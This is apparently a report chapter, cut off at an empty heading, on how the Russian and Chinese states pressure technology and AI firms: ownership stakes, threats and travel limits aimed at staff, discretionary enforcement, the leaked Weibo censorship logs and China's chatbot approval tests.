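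Yandex's Russian managers took 35%, a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil took 15% and three little-known investors took the other half. They bought through a type of fund that does not have to name its beneficiaries. Mironenko pointed out that the named investors could later sell their stakes without anyone noticing. Some later changes did become public. Alexander Chachava, who held 19.69%, left the board in November 2026 after the European Union sanctioned him, according to Kommersant's *Александр Чачава покинул совет директоров «Яндекса»* (2026). Two weeks later, CNews' *Новый акционер «Яндекса» не продержался и двух лет* (2026) reported that a 6.8% stake had passed to new owners for the second time since mid-2025. Neither change shows whether the named shareholders act for anyone else.

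Each of Yandex's bargains held for less time than the one before: ten years for the golden share, just over two for the foundation, and less than two for the sale of the news service. This fits Schelling's argument that a concession invites a larger demand, although the war would probably have shortened any bargain. The threat of a change of owner had already been enough to end Yandex's neutral news ranking by 2017, when Volozh still controlled the company and its shares traded in New York.

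### VKontakte after Durov

Pavel Durov, the co-founder and chief executive of VKontakte, refused state demands of the kind Yandex tried to bargain over. In December 2011, during protests over election fraud, the security service, the FSB, asked him to close opposition groups on the network. He declined and published the request. Two years later the FSB demanded personal data on the organisers of groups supporting the Kyiv protests, and in March 2014 prosecutors told him to shut down Navalny's anti-corruption group. By his own account he refused both.

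Durov's control of VKontakte was weakening at the same time. In April 2013 his two co-founders sold their combined 48% to United Capital Partners, a Russian investment firm. Durov owned 12% and could vote the 40% that belonged to Mail.ru Group, part of Usmanov's business empire. In January 2014 he sold his stake to Ivan Tavrin, the head of a mobile phone company that Usmanov controlled. Tavrin passed it on to Mail.ru, which then had a majority. In April VKontakte dismissed Durov, and he left Russia to concentrate on Telegram, the messaging service he had founded in 2013.

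The sequence suggests political pressure, but there were also commercial disputes. United Capital Partners accused Durov of building Telegram with VKontakte's resources. Officially, he was dismissed because he had submitted a resignation letter and failed to withdraw it properly. No order from an official to buy the shares or remove him has come to light. Durov said that the company had come under the control of Usmanov and Igor Sechin, the head of the state oil company Rosneft.

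Nine years later, *Not OK on VK* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, compared what people could find and open on VKontakte from Canada, Ukraine and Russia. It found that VKontakte blocked 94,942 videos, 1,569 community accounts and 787 personal accounts in Russia. The blocked material included independent journalism, LGBTIQ content and posts about protests, Ukraine and Belarus. In Canada VKontakte mostly blocked music videos and other entertainment. In Ukraine the study found no blocking by VKontakte itself, although most internet providers there blocked the whole site.

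VKontakte often gave a legal reason when it blocked an account. The researchers worked out from these notices that takedown orders arrived about 30 times as fast in the eight months after the invasion as before it. Their totals are minimums because they could count only what their searches found. Comparing countries also misses anything VKontakte deleted everywhere and anything users were too frightened to post.

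The study doesn't show how much of this blocking resulted from the change of owner. VKontakte under Durov might have resisted longer, but by 2022 Russian law allowed up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army, and few companies with staff in Moscow could have kept refusing. Yandex dropped the same independent outlets from its search results as VKontakte did in the spring of 2022, even though Volozh's family trust still had 45.1% of Yandex's votes. New owners probably mattered more in 2014, when the law was less strict and a chief executive's refusal could still keep a group online.

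### Special management shares and party committees in China

The Chinese state often takes a stake of about 1% in an internet company's main domestic subsidiary. Officials call these stakes "special management shares", China's version of the golden share. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, provided for such shares in qualifying companies in its 2017 rules on internet news services. Companies with ties to the regulator bought 1% of a subsidiary of the microblogging service Weibo in 2020 and, in 2021, 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. In January 2023 another such investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary.

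Weibo described its investor's rights in annual reports to American regulators. In 2023, the Financial Times reported the investor's rights in the ByteDance subsidiary, based on the subsidiary's charter. Both sets of rights go well beyond those Sberbank received in 2009.

| Company | Holder | Documented rights |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex, 2009 | Sberbank | Veto over any holding above 25% |
| Yandex, 2019 | Public Interest Foundation | Veto over any holding above 10%; two board nominees; vetoes on transfers of data and intellectual property |
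| Weibo subsidiary, 2020 | Company with ties to the internet regulator | One of three directors; veto over some content decisions and some fundraising |
| ByteDance subsidiary, 2021 | Company with ties to the internet regulator | One of three directors; a say in strategy, mergers and senior appointments; choice of the chief content censor |

These shares are in domestic subsidiaries that hold Chinese licences, while foreign investors usually own shares in a parent company registered abroad. The state's shares therefore do not in themselves give it control of the whole company, although commentators often assume they do. ByteDance says the arrangement does not affect its business outside China, including TikTok. It is not publicly known how often the state's directors have used their powers, or whether they have ever overruled management.

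A regulator that can withdraw a licence hardly needs a shareholder's veto to get a post removed. The board seat may be more useful as a source of information, because a director hears of plans early and can object before the company commits to them. Managers who know this may drop a proposal before it reaches the board. Such anticipatory compliance would not appear in a record of vetoes.

Party committees are far more common. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In state-owned companies, the party constitution gives the committee a leading role in major decisions. In private companies, the committee's formal role is looser. It is supposed to see that the party's policies are carried out, make sure the company obeys the law and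 look after relations with staff, but the constitution gives it no veto over products or research.

A private company's party committee can still matter if its secretary is also a senior executive, as at ByteDance, where the secretary was the editor-in-chief. In 2018, after regulators shut down a popular joke-sharing app, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published a letter of apology. In it he promised to strengthen party work in the company and to expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The letter shows that he expected officials to value both promises, but not that the committee took part in the decision to hire reviewers.

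ByteDance and Alibaba also develop leading AI models. The documented rights cover content, finance and appointments, so they most directly affect what a chatbot may say. None explicitly covers tests for dangerous capabilities, although a director with a say in strategy and senior appointments could affect such tests indirectly.

### DeepSeek's new shareholders

State money is so common in Chinese technology that its presence alone reveals little about a company. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

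DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was an exception until June 2026, when it raised money from outsiders for the first time. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion). A large state semiconductor fund was expected to lead the round, but the founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, invested the most, about 20 billion yuan of his own money. At that valuation, the other investors together received only about 7.5% of the company.

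Liang therefore kept control. The national AI fund, a state investment vehicle, reportedly received voting rights that ordinary investors did not. If so, the terms resemble a golden share in one respect, because they would give the state more influence than private investors in the same funding round. But the votes from a small holding cannot outweigh a founder's large majority unless they come with a veto or a board seat.

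The next round, in October, was about twice as large. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from leading Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. A larger state holding gives officials another way to influence the company, besides the reported limits on its employees' travel.

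Nobody has shown that these investors have affected DeepSeek's safety practice. The company had no outside shareholders before June 2026, so the investors can't be responsible for its earlier safety record. It is also unclear which way they would push. State shareholders might press for faster releases to compete with American developers, or they might insist that DeepSeek keep the domestic safety commitments it signed in 2024 with a ministry's backing. Liang told investors before the June round that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

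## Threatening employees and founders

Officials can influence a company by threatening the people who work there, even if the state owns no part of it. Russian authorities fined Western platforms for years with little effect. In September 2021, security agents reportedly threatened Google's and Apple's representatives in Moscow, and both companies complied almost immediately.

### Why a prison threat works when a fine does not

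Shareholders pay a company's fines, and in a large company they may hardly notice. Soldatov and Borogan, Russian journalists who specialise in the security services, describe how platforms reacted to a 2014 law that required them to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. Google, Twitter and Facebook sent senior people to Moscow for talks and then quietly ignored the law. Russian courts fined them, but the fines were too small to make them comply.

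When the state threatens to imprison the person who runs a company, as it can with a Russian chief executive, the company's own interest in the policy hardly matters. At a foreign company, the person under threat often has no power to decide. Google's head office in California could refuse a Russian demand without anyone there risking arrest. But executives who would accept a fine on principle may be unwilling to let a colleague go to prison for their decision. This kind of pressure works best on companies that care about their staff, so a conscientious company may give way sooner.

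Threatening someone also has few drawbacks for the state. When Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, slowed traffic to Twitter in March 2021, it accidentally shut down the Kremlin's website, according to Soldatov and Borogan. A visit to one person's home, by contrast, disturbs nobody else, may never become public, and leaves the company no time to go to court.

A threat against an employee or founder is much weaker if that person can leave the country, as Durov did after refusing to hand over VKontakte users' data. Russia and China have both adopted measures that keep people within the state's reach.

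### The removal of the Smart Voting app

Smart Voting, a project of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, recommended the candidate in each race who was most likely to defeat the governing party, United Russia. In 2021 that candidate was usually a Communist. Meduza's *‘We know this stuff is complicated, but’* (2021) cites an estimate by two political scientists that a recommendation could raise a candidate's result in big cities by 5–6%. Navalny's team distributed the recommendations partly through a mobile app, which Russians downloaded from Apple's and Google's stores.

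On 19 August 2021 Roskomnadzor ordered both companies to remove the app because of its links to Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, which Russia had banned as extremist. The companies left it up for four weeks while officials increased the pressure. The Foreign Ministry summoned the American ambassador. Bailiffs went to Google's Moscow office to enforce a court order against showing the phrase "smart voting" in search results. A wool manufacturer had won that order after acquiring the trademark in circumstances Meduza calls mysterious.

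On 16 September, the day before voting began, representatives of Apple and Google appeared before a commission of the upper house of parliament. They could not say what their companies would do, according to Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021), and a Roskomnadzor official warned of fines. Meyer (2021) reports in *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* that Vasily Piskarev, the head of a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, said publicly that the companies' staff could face criminal charges.

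By the next morning, the app was gone from both stores. NetBlocks (2021), which monitors internet restrictions, found the app unavailable in Russia but still available in the other countries it checked.

Officials had also made threats in private. Human Rights Watch (2021) cites a New York Times report that Google removed the app after the authorities named employees in Russia whom they would prosecute. The Washington Post published a fuller account in March 2022, which Slashdot's *How Putin's Pre-War Moves Against Google and Apple Prepared His Clampdown* quotes at length. Agents came to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her she would go to prison unless the app was gone within 24 hours. Google moved her to a hotel, where she checked in under an assumed name. The same agents, whom company officials believed to be from the security service, the FSB, then came to her room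 and told her time was running out. The app was gone within hours. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience.

The accounts of these private threats come from unnamed sources. In the Post's story, Miller and Menn (2022) report that Apple declined to comment and Google did not answer their questions directly. But Piskarev made his threat openly, and it matches what the unnamed sources described.

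Apple told the app's developers that the app contained illegal content and enabled election interference. These legal grounds can't be the whole reason for the removal, since both companies had resisted Roskomnadzor's order for four weeks. The Hill's *Apple puts Putin opposition app back on Russia App Store* reports that Google restored the app soon after the election, although Navalny's organisation was still banned. Apple didn't restore it until the spring of 2022. Fear for staff explains why the companies gave in after four weeks, and why Google reversed its decision so soon, better than a change of legal opinion does, although the threat of fines on the same day may have contributed.

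Besides removing the app, Apple suspended its Russian users' access to Private Relay, a new service that hid their internet addresses and browsing. Google also reportedly restricted YouTube videos and Google Docs files that listed the recommended candidates. Human Rights Watch criticised both companies for failing to explain themselves, and argued that they should have seen the confrontation coming.

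Google's position changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By May 2022 it had moved most of its employees out of Russia, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Kyiv Independent. Platforma's *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship*, a policy paper by the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, compares how Apple and Google later handled virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to reach blocked sites. In 2024 and 2025 Apple removed at least 98 VPN apps from its Russian store, while Google resisted more than 200 removal requests and kept most of the apps.

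This contrast fits the idea that a company can resist more easily once its people are safe. But even after moving its staff, Google removed more than half of the search links that Russia asked it to delete in 2024. Apple's conduct may also have a commercial explanation. It said in late 2024 that disobeying Russian law could leave it unable to run an App Store there, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) reports that Apple's removals at the Russian authorities' request rose from seven in 2022 to 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025. No one has reported a prison threat behind those later removals.

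### Russia's "hostage law"

Google and Apple had people in Moscow whom agents could visit, but many other platforms did not. On 1 July 2021, eleven weeks before the Smart Voting removal, President Putin had signed a law to change that.

The law covers foreign internet companies with at least 500,000 daily users in Russia if they publish in Russian, aim advertising at Russians, process Russians' data or receive payments from them. Each company must open a branch, representative office or subsidiary in Russia and an account with the regulator, Roskomnadzor (Richter, 2021, *Foreign IT giants receive special law*). Roskomnadzor can punish a company that refuses by banning its advertising, removing it from search results, restricting payments to it, or blocking it altogether. The duty to open an office began on 1 January 2022.

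Western technology companies already had Russian offices, but regulators complained that these offices handled sales, marketing or development and had no authority over legal matters. Interfax's *Putin signs into law bill on 'grounding' Google, Facebook, other IT giants* (2021) reports that the new offices could be held liable for the parent company's violations. According to the Washington Post, American executives called the law the "hostage law" because it put employees where the state could arrest them for what their employers did.

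The law's declared purpose was to create equal conditions for Russian and foreign companies. *Landing Law* (2021), a briefing by the international law firm Clifford Chance, calls the protection of Russian users a pretext and says the main goal was to let the authorities use the same enforcement measures against foreign companies as against Russian ones. The official argument has some merit, since a company that earns money in a country should be answerable there. The European Union also requires certain foreign platforms to appoint a local legal representative who can be held liable. Russia's law differs in what officials can do to that representative, because equal treatment with Russian companies meant exposure to the same police and courts that Yandex's managers feared.

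Roskomnadzor put 13 companies on its list in November 2021. By 16 February 2022, only Apple and Spotify had met all the requirements, according to Global Voices' *What does Russia's new “hostage-taking” law mean for social media companies?* (2022). TikTok, Viber and Likee had completed some of the steps, while Google, Meta and Telegram had completed none. Two companies that were not on the list, the games developer Wargaming and the online retailer AliExpress, had registered Russian entities anyway. They seem to have complied in anticipation, although both may also have had commercial reasons.

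Roskomsvoboda expected most companies to send "hostages" because the Russian market was too valuable to abandon. Russia invaded Ukraine eight days after that count and soon blocked Facebook and Twitter, so the law was never properly tested as a way to pressure those companies. The Smart Voting case remains better evidence of the risks a local office can create for a company.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

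China has long restricted travel by people whose knowledge it considers sensitive, including nuclear scientists, leading academics and executives of state-owned companies. Reports of similar limits at private AI companies began in 2025.

In March that year The Information reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with DeepSeek, that the company's executives had barred some of its model developers from travelling abroad freely. Two other people said that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, was screening potential investors before they could meet its leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that employees had to surrender their passports, but says it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. Executives may have announced a rule that officials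 wanted, or they may have acted on their own because they feared losing engineers to competitors.

That month, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips outright.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring certain people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). This wider rule applied to founders and researchers as well as executives, and officials chose them by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Some engineers had previously had to report their travel plans, but had not always needed permission.

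This account also depends on unnamed sources. Ghosh (2026) notes in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Nobody outside knows how many people the rule covers. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers handing their passports to their employers, sometimes under company policy and sometimes under government guidance, and calls this an informal exit ban without judicial review. Because the restriction can come from either the company or the government, an engineer might not know whom to challenge.

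The state has since put some of its powers into published rules. From 15 September 2026, officials can bar people from leaving China if they suspect them of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the state newspaper China Daily as saying that the changes would "standardize exit-entry management". But the rule gives officials wide discretion, since they need only suspect a breach and a possible threat, and this limits how far publishing it advances the rule of law. *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts were concerned about the rule's breadth.

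Two weeks later, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, reported that the approval requirement now extended to the spouses and children of leading AI specialists. The requirement covered even short private trips.

Chinese officials' stated and reported reasons mostly concern protecting technology. They fear that experts will leak secrets, that American companies will acquire valuable know-how, and that foreign governments will detain executives as bargaining chips. These fears have some basis. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at America's request in 2018, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that American companies were offering AI staff tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but its engineers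 could still leak which training methods failed and what the company plans next.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the reported limits on families, since a researcher's child is unlikely to know anything about training methods. But keeping the child in the country makes the researcher more likely to return from a conference. If the report is accurate, the policy is at least partly meant to keep researchers from leaving, and it gives officials influence over them whether or not officials intended that.

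The controls may also hurt the industry they are meant to protect. Bloomberg pointed out that ambitious engineers might leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. In *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, Nusca (2026) quotes Damien Ma, director of the think tank Carnegie China, who thinks that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent.

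### Manus and Meta

Manus, which develops AI agents, shows how far this influence can reach. The company started in China and then moved its headquarters to Singapore. On 29 December 2025, the American company Meta acquired it for a reported $2 billion. By then, little of the business formally remained in China.

In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the acquisition of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that the acquisition had been prohibited under a security review of foreign investment, and ordered the parties to reverse it.

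Meta complied. From the start of June it shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the period of Meta's ownership (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026). By early September Manus was operating under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

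The United States and many European countries also review foreign takeovers of AI companies, so China's review was not unusual in itself. In January, the month after Meta bought the company, the Ministry of Commerce named the kinds of rules it was applying. China also had a plausible interest in the technology, since at least some of the early work was done there. The reported exit bans went further, because they put personal pressure on the founders before officials had decided whether the deal was lawful. It is not clear how much the bans mattered, because Meta sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese companies and so had its own reasons not to defy Beijing.

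Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, but its founders were still within China's reach and still had ties to the country. Yandex had a similar problem because its parent company was Dutch but its engineers, users and revenue were mostly in Russia. An AI developer that moves abroad to escape discretionary pressure would have to consider where its key people travel, where their parents live and where it developed its technology. Google protected its Russian staff more by relocating them than it could have by changing where it was registered.

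Beijing's decision to block the Manus deal appears to have influenced other Chinese companies. The Next Web reports that several AI startups, including Moonshot AI, were considering moving their legal home back to mainland China after the decision. Officials had also signalled that companies registered offshore would find it harder to list their shares in China.

### Possible effects on safety promises

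No one has reported that Chinese officials used travel controls to change a developer's safety practices. The controls' possible effects on AI safety are therefore inferred from how they work and from how Russia used threats against staff.

Threats against employees would weaken some promises of outside testing more than others. Anyone abroad can download a model whose weights DeepSeek has published and test it without help from the company's employees. But outsiders who want to examine an unreleased model, or learn which dangerous behaviours appeared in training, need help from the people who built it. An engineer might worry that officials would treat such help as an unauthorised technology export. Even if the company had promised to cooperate, the engineer could leave out the most useful details, and the testers might never notice.

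Whistleblowers would face a greater risk. An employee who believes that a company is hiding a dangerous capability may want to tell a foreign journalist or safety institute, and may need to leave the country afterwards. Travel controls make leaving harder, and controls on families mean that someone who gets out may have to leave a spouse or children behind. Chinese technology workers have also seen Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, drop out of public view for months after he criticised regulators in 2020. Employees could still take their concerns to a Chinese ministry, which might well want to know about a dangerous model. The controls could therefore weaken outside scrutiny of Chinese developers without weakening scrutiny by their own government.

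Travel controls may hinder foreign cooperation mainly by making researchers less candid. Researchers from different countries often exchange warnings informally, before anyone is ready to publish. If Chinese researchers need permission for each trip, officials decide who attends a meeting, and those who attend know that a careless remark could keep them from the next one. Their foreign colleagues cannot easily tell whether silence about a risk means that the risk is small. But a delegation that travels with official approval may be able to make commitments that the state will support, which matters for any agreement between governments. Cooperation that requires neither travel nor secrets, such as running the same test on a published model in two countries and comparing results, should be least affected.

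## Licences, investigations and fines at the regulator's choice

Regulators can put pressure on a whole industry through their ordinary powers over licences, mergers and data, while exit bans and visits from security agents target a few people at a time. Every country has such powers, but Chinese companies have particular reason to fear them because the rules are broad, most large companies have broken some of them, and officials choose which breaches to pursue and when.

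China's Anti-Monopoly Law has required companies to report large mergers since 2008, but internet companies mostly ignored the requirement. Foreign investors held these companies through contracts of doubtful legality, and for years the regulator left the companies' deals alone. In December 2020 it fined Alibaba and two other companies 500,000 yuan (about $76,000) each for unreported deals. On one day in November 2021 it penalised 43 more such deals. The fines were trivial, but every large internet company now knew that officials could reopen its old deals whenever they liked.

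### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment service Alipay. In the autumn of 2020 it was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. China's securities regulator cleared the Shanghai part on 21 October. Three days later Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, told a finance conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that international banking rules were like an old people's club.

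On 2 November four agencies summoned Ma and two Ant executives, and regulators published draft rules that would make online lending much less profitable. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale the next day. It said the meeting and the changing rules were material events that might leave Ant unable to meet the conditions for listing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

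Ma then stayed out of public view until 20 January 2021, when he appeared in a short video for rural teachers. No authority charged him with an offence, and no evidence has emerged that anyone detained him. He gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

Alibaba and Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, received the biggest fines of the campaign. A further fine for Ant came a year after Didi's.

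| Company | Date | Penalty | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | November 2020 | Suspension of share sale | Listing rules on material changes |
| Alibaba | April 2021 | 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | Anti-Monopoly Law: abuse of a dominant position |
| Didi | July 2022 | 8.03 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), plus 1 million yuan each for two executives | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law |
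| Ant | July 2023 | 7.12 billion yuan (just under $1 billion) | Financial rules on governance, consumer protection, payments and money laundering |

Didi's case shows how much a regulator can do before it reaches a decision. The company listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. According to press reports, the internet regulator had suggested a delay but not ordered one. The regulator announced a cybersecurity review two days after the listing, and two days after that it told app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi could not sign up new users for about 18 months, which probably hurt it more than the fine. It left the New York exchange in June 2022, a month before it learned the size of the fine.

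Two of the three statutes cited in the final decision took effect in autumn 2021, after the review had begun. The regulator said Didi's violations had started in 2015 and were continuing, so it did not have to apply the new laws only to old conduct. It also said some of Didi's data processing had seriously endangered national security, but did not publish the details.

Three days after the Alibaba fine, regulators summoned 34 internet companies, told them to learn from Alibaba's example and gave them a month to find and correct their own violations. The companies then published pledges to obey the law. Later that year Alibaba promised to spend 100 billion yuan by 2025 on "common prosperity", Xi's programme for reducing inequality, and Tencent set aside a similar amount for social causes. No statute required either company to do so. They were complying in anticipation of government demands,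 although both could also expect some goodwill in return.

### Real problems, convenient timing

Defenders of the campaign argue, with good reason, that the regulators were dealing with real abuses. By mid-2020 Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of outstanding consumer loans. It kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books, while banks and other investors bore the rest of the risk. The draft rules would have made online lenders supply at least 30% of any loan they issued jointly with a bank. The central bank had published stricter rules for financial conglomerates in September, before Ma's speech.

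Alibaba had been forcing merchants to choose between its sites and those of its competitors, a practice that competition authorities elsewhere would also investigate. It was fined 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, and the law allowed up to 10%. The company's shares rose on the next trading day, so investors had apparently feared something worse. According to the regulator, Didi had collected about 107 million facial recognition records from passengers and almost 12 million screenshots from users' phones.

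But these problems do not explain the timing. Alibaba's rival JD.com had been complaining about the exclusive deals since 2015. The securities regulator had seen Ant's accounts when it cleared the share sale, and could have asked for more capital then. The rules may have been sensible, but officials enforced them suddenly, just after a famous businessman criticised them in public. Another executive would reasonably conclude that criticising a regulator is dangerous, even if every penalty was justified.

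### Why enforcement swings

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes a "dynamic pyramid" whose three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Her explanation does not depend on Xi's anger at one speech. She told Tech Policy Press, in the interview *How China Regulates Tech*, that Chinese law and the intensity of its enforcement can change all the time, so she wanted a framework that would outlast any particular statute.

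Hierarchy means a few leaders set the direction and the agencies below them follow. While the leaders want growth, an agency that disrupts a successful industry risks being blamed for the damage. Companies also lobby officials, and bad news reaches the leaders slowly. So problems build up for years with little enforcement.

Regulation becomes volatile when the leaders finally notice a problem and show their displeasure. Agencies then compete to prove their loyalty, and the risk for officials is now doing too little. Several regulators act at once, none is responsible for the combined effect on the companies, and courts rarely restrain them.

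The system is fragile because such a campaign can do more harm than the leaders intended. Share prices fall, investors leave and companies stop hiring. The leaders then signal that they want growth again, and the agencies ease enforcement as quickly as they had tightened it. Chinese leaders began promising support for internet companies in the spring of 2022, while Didi was still under review. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row when Xi met leading entrepreneurs.

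This account explains why so many agencies acted within months of each other after years of neglect. One leader's quarrel with one businessman does not explain that. The earlier neglect was partly due to limited capacity, since three separate agencies shared responsibility for antitrust until 2018. But the theory explains past swings in enforcement better than it predicts when the next one will come.

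Zhang sees the same pattern in AI. In another interview, The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she discusses her view that regulators have been rather lax with AI companies to give them an advantage over American and European competitors. If she is right, a Chinese developer that has had little trouble from regulators so far should not expect that to last. A serious accident, or a change of mood among China's leaders, could bring penalties for conduct that officials had tolerated for years.

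### The leaked Weibo logs

Even under such regulators, companies do not obey every order. The best evidence comes from Weibo, China's largest microblogging service, whose parent company was then Sina. A former employee of its censorship department gave several hundred pages of logs to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom organisation. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) describes the logs, which have 8,427 entries, as covering most of the department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014. Each document listed one shift's instructions to the censors, who then numbered about 150.

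According to the former employee, a government relations specialist at Sina received orders from various agencies, often through messaging apps, and passed them to the censorship managers. Some orders named specific posts or accounts, while others were vague guidelines the specialist brought back from government meetings. The internet regulator had the most authority, but even the Ministry of Agriculture could order Weibo to remove posts.

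*The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) annotated the logs and found that Sina disobeyed 16% of the government's directives. The main reason was competition with Tencent, which ran a rival microblogging service. Sina did not want to censor more strictly than Tencent because users might leave. The paper also found that having many separate authorities increased disobedience. Sina probably had less to fear from a minor ministry than from the internet regulator.

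CPJ's examples show how this worked day to day. In January 2013 journalists at Southern Weekly, an outspoken newspaper, protested after someone changed their new year editorial to praise the Communist Party. Weibo's managers told the censors to remove posts attacking the provincial propaganda chief but to leave ordinary criticism alone. The next day the managers told them not to be stricter than Tencent. Managers often preferred milder measures than deletion, such as blocking users from sharing a post or making it visible only to its author, who would not know it was hidden.

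Sina had less leeway on the most sensitive subjects. After an attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, censors were told in the log to remove posts blaming the police or ethnic policy, and were warned: "The police are watching. Everyone, be careful." Sina also knew the risk of misjudging its position, because the authorities had closed Fanfou, an earlier microblogging service, for 16 months after users posted about riots in Xinjiang.

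Sina would not confirm that the logs were authentic. They cover only one company and end in 2014, before the campaign against Ant and Alibaba, so the rate of disobedience may be much lower today. A company that protects some posts may also fail to protect the people who write them. *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) found that social media companies selectively report users to the government, and that who is posting often matters more than what they post.

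Sina used its freedom to keep its users. An AI developer might likewise quietly ignore an order that would drive its customers to a competitor, but it has no such commercial reason to keep a safety policy that slows down its product. Competition could even lead developers to evade a government order to be more careful, if they thought their rivals were evading it too.

### How a chatbot gets approved

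Chinese regulators acted on generative AI before problems built up. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company uses only internally or for research. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which describes nearly any general-purpose chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before its release.

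Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The content it bans includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and material that harms "the nation's image", which is much harder to define. The final text was milder than the April 2023 draft, which would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. They now only have to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. This fits Zhang's view that regulators have been relatively gentle with AI.

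A technical standard from February 2024 turned the vague wording into tests. It divides 31 risks into five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer has to do the following, among other things:

- Check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable.
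- Keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.
- Write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, try a sample of them on the model, and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time.
- Show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse.
- Show that it refuses no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture.

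The last test prevents a developer from avoiding risk by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The developer runs these tests itself or hires someone to run them, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there can question the chatbot themselves before sending the application to Beijing.

The 2024 standard also told developers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. These dangers are the main concern of the safety frameworks that Western developers publish, but the standard set no test or pass mark for any of them. Chinese developers did, however, have to prove with numbers that their chatbots were politically reliable.

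Registration has since become routine. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* counts 611 registered services and 306 registered apps by November 2025. A revised version of the technical standard became a national standard that month. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and raises the maximum fines for several offences. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* still described the political and ideological controls on generative AI as extensive.

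Regulators also check chatbots after approval. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" that ran from April to July 2025. According to the regulator's own report, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

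### Political questions put to Chinese and foreign models

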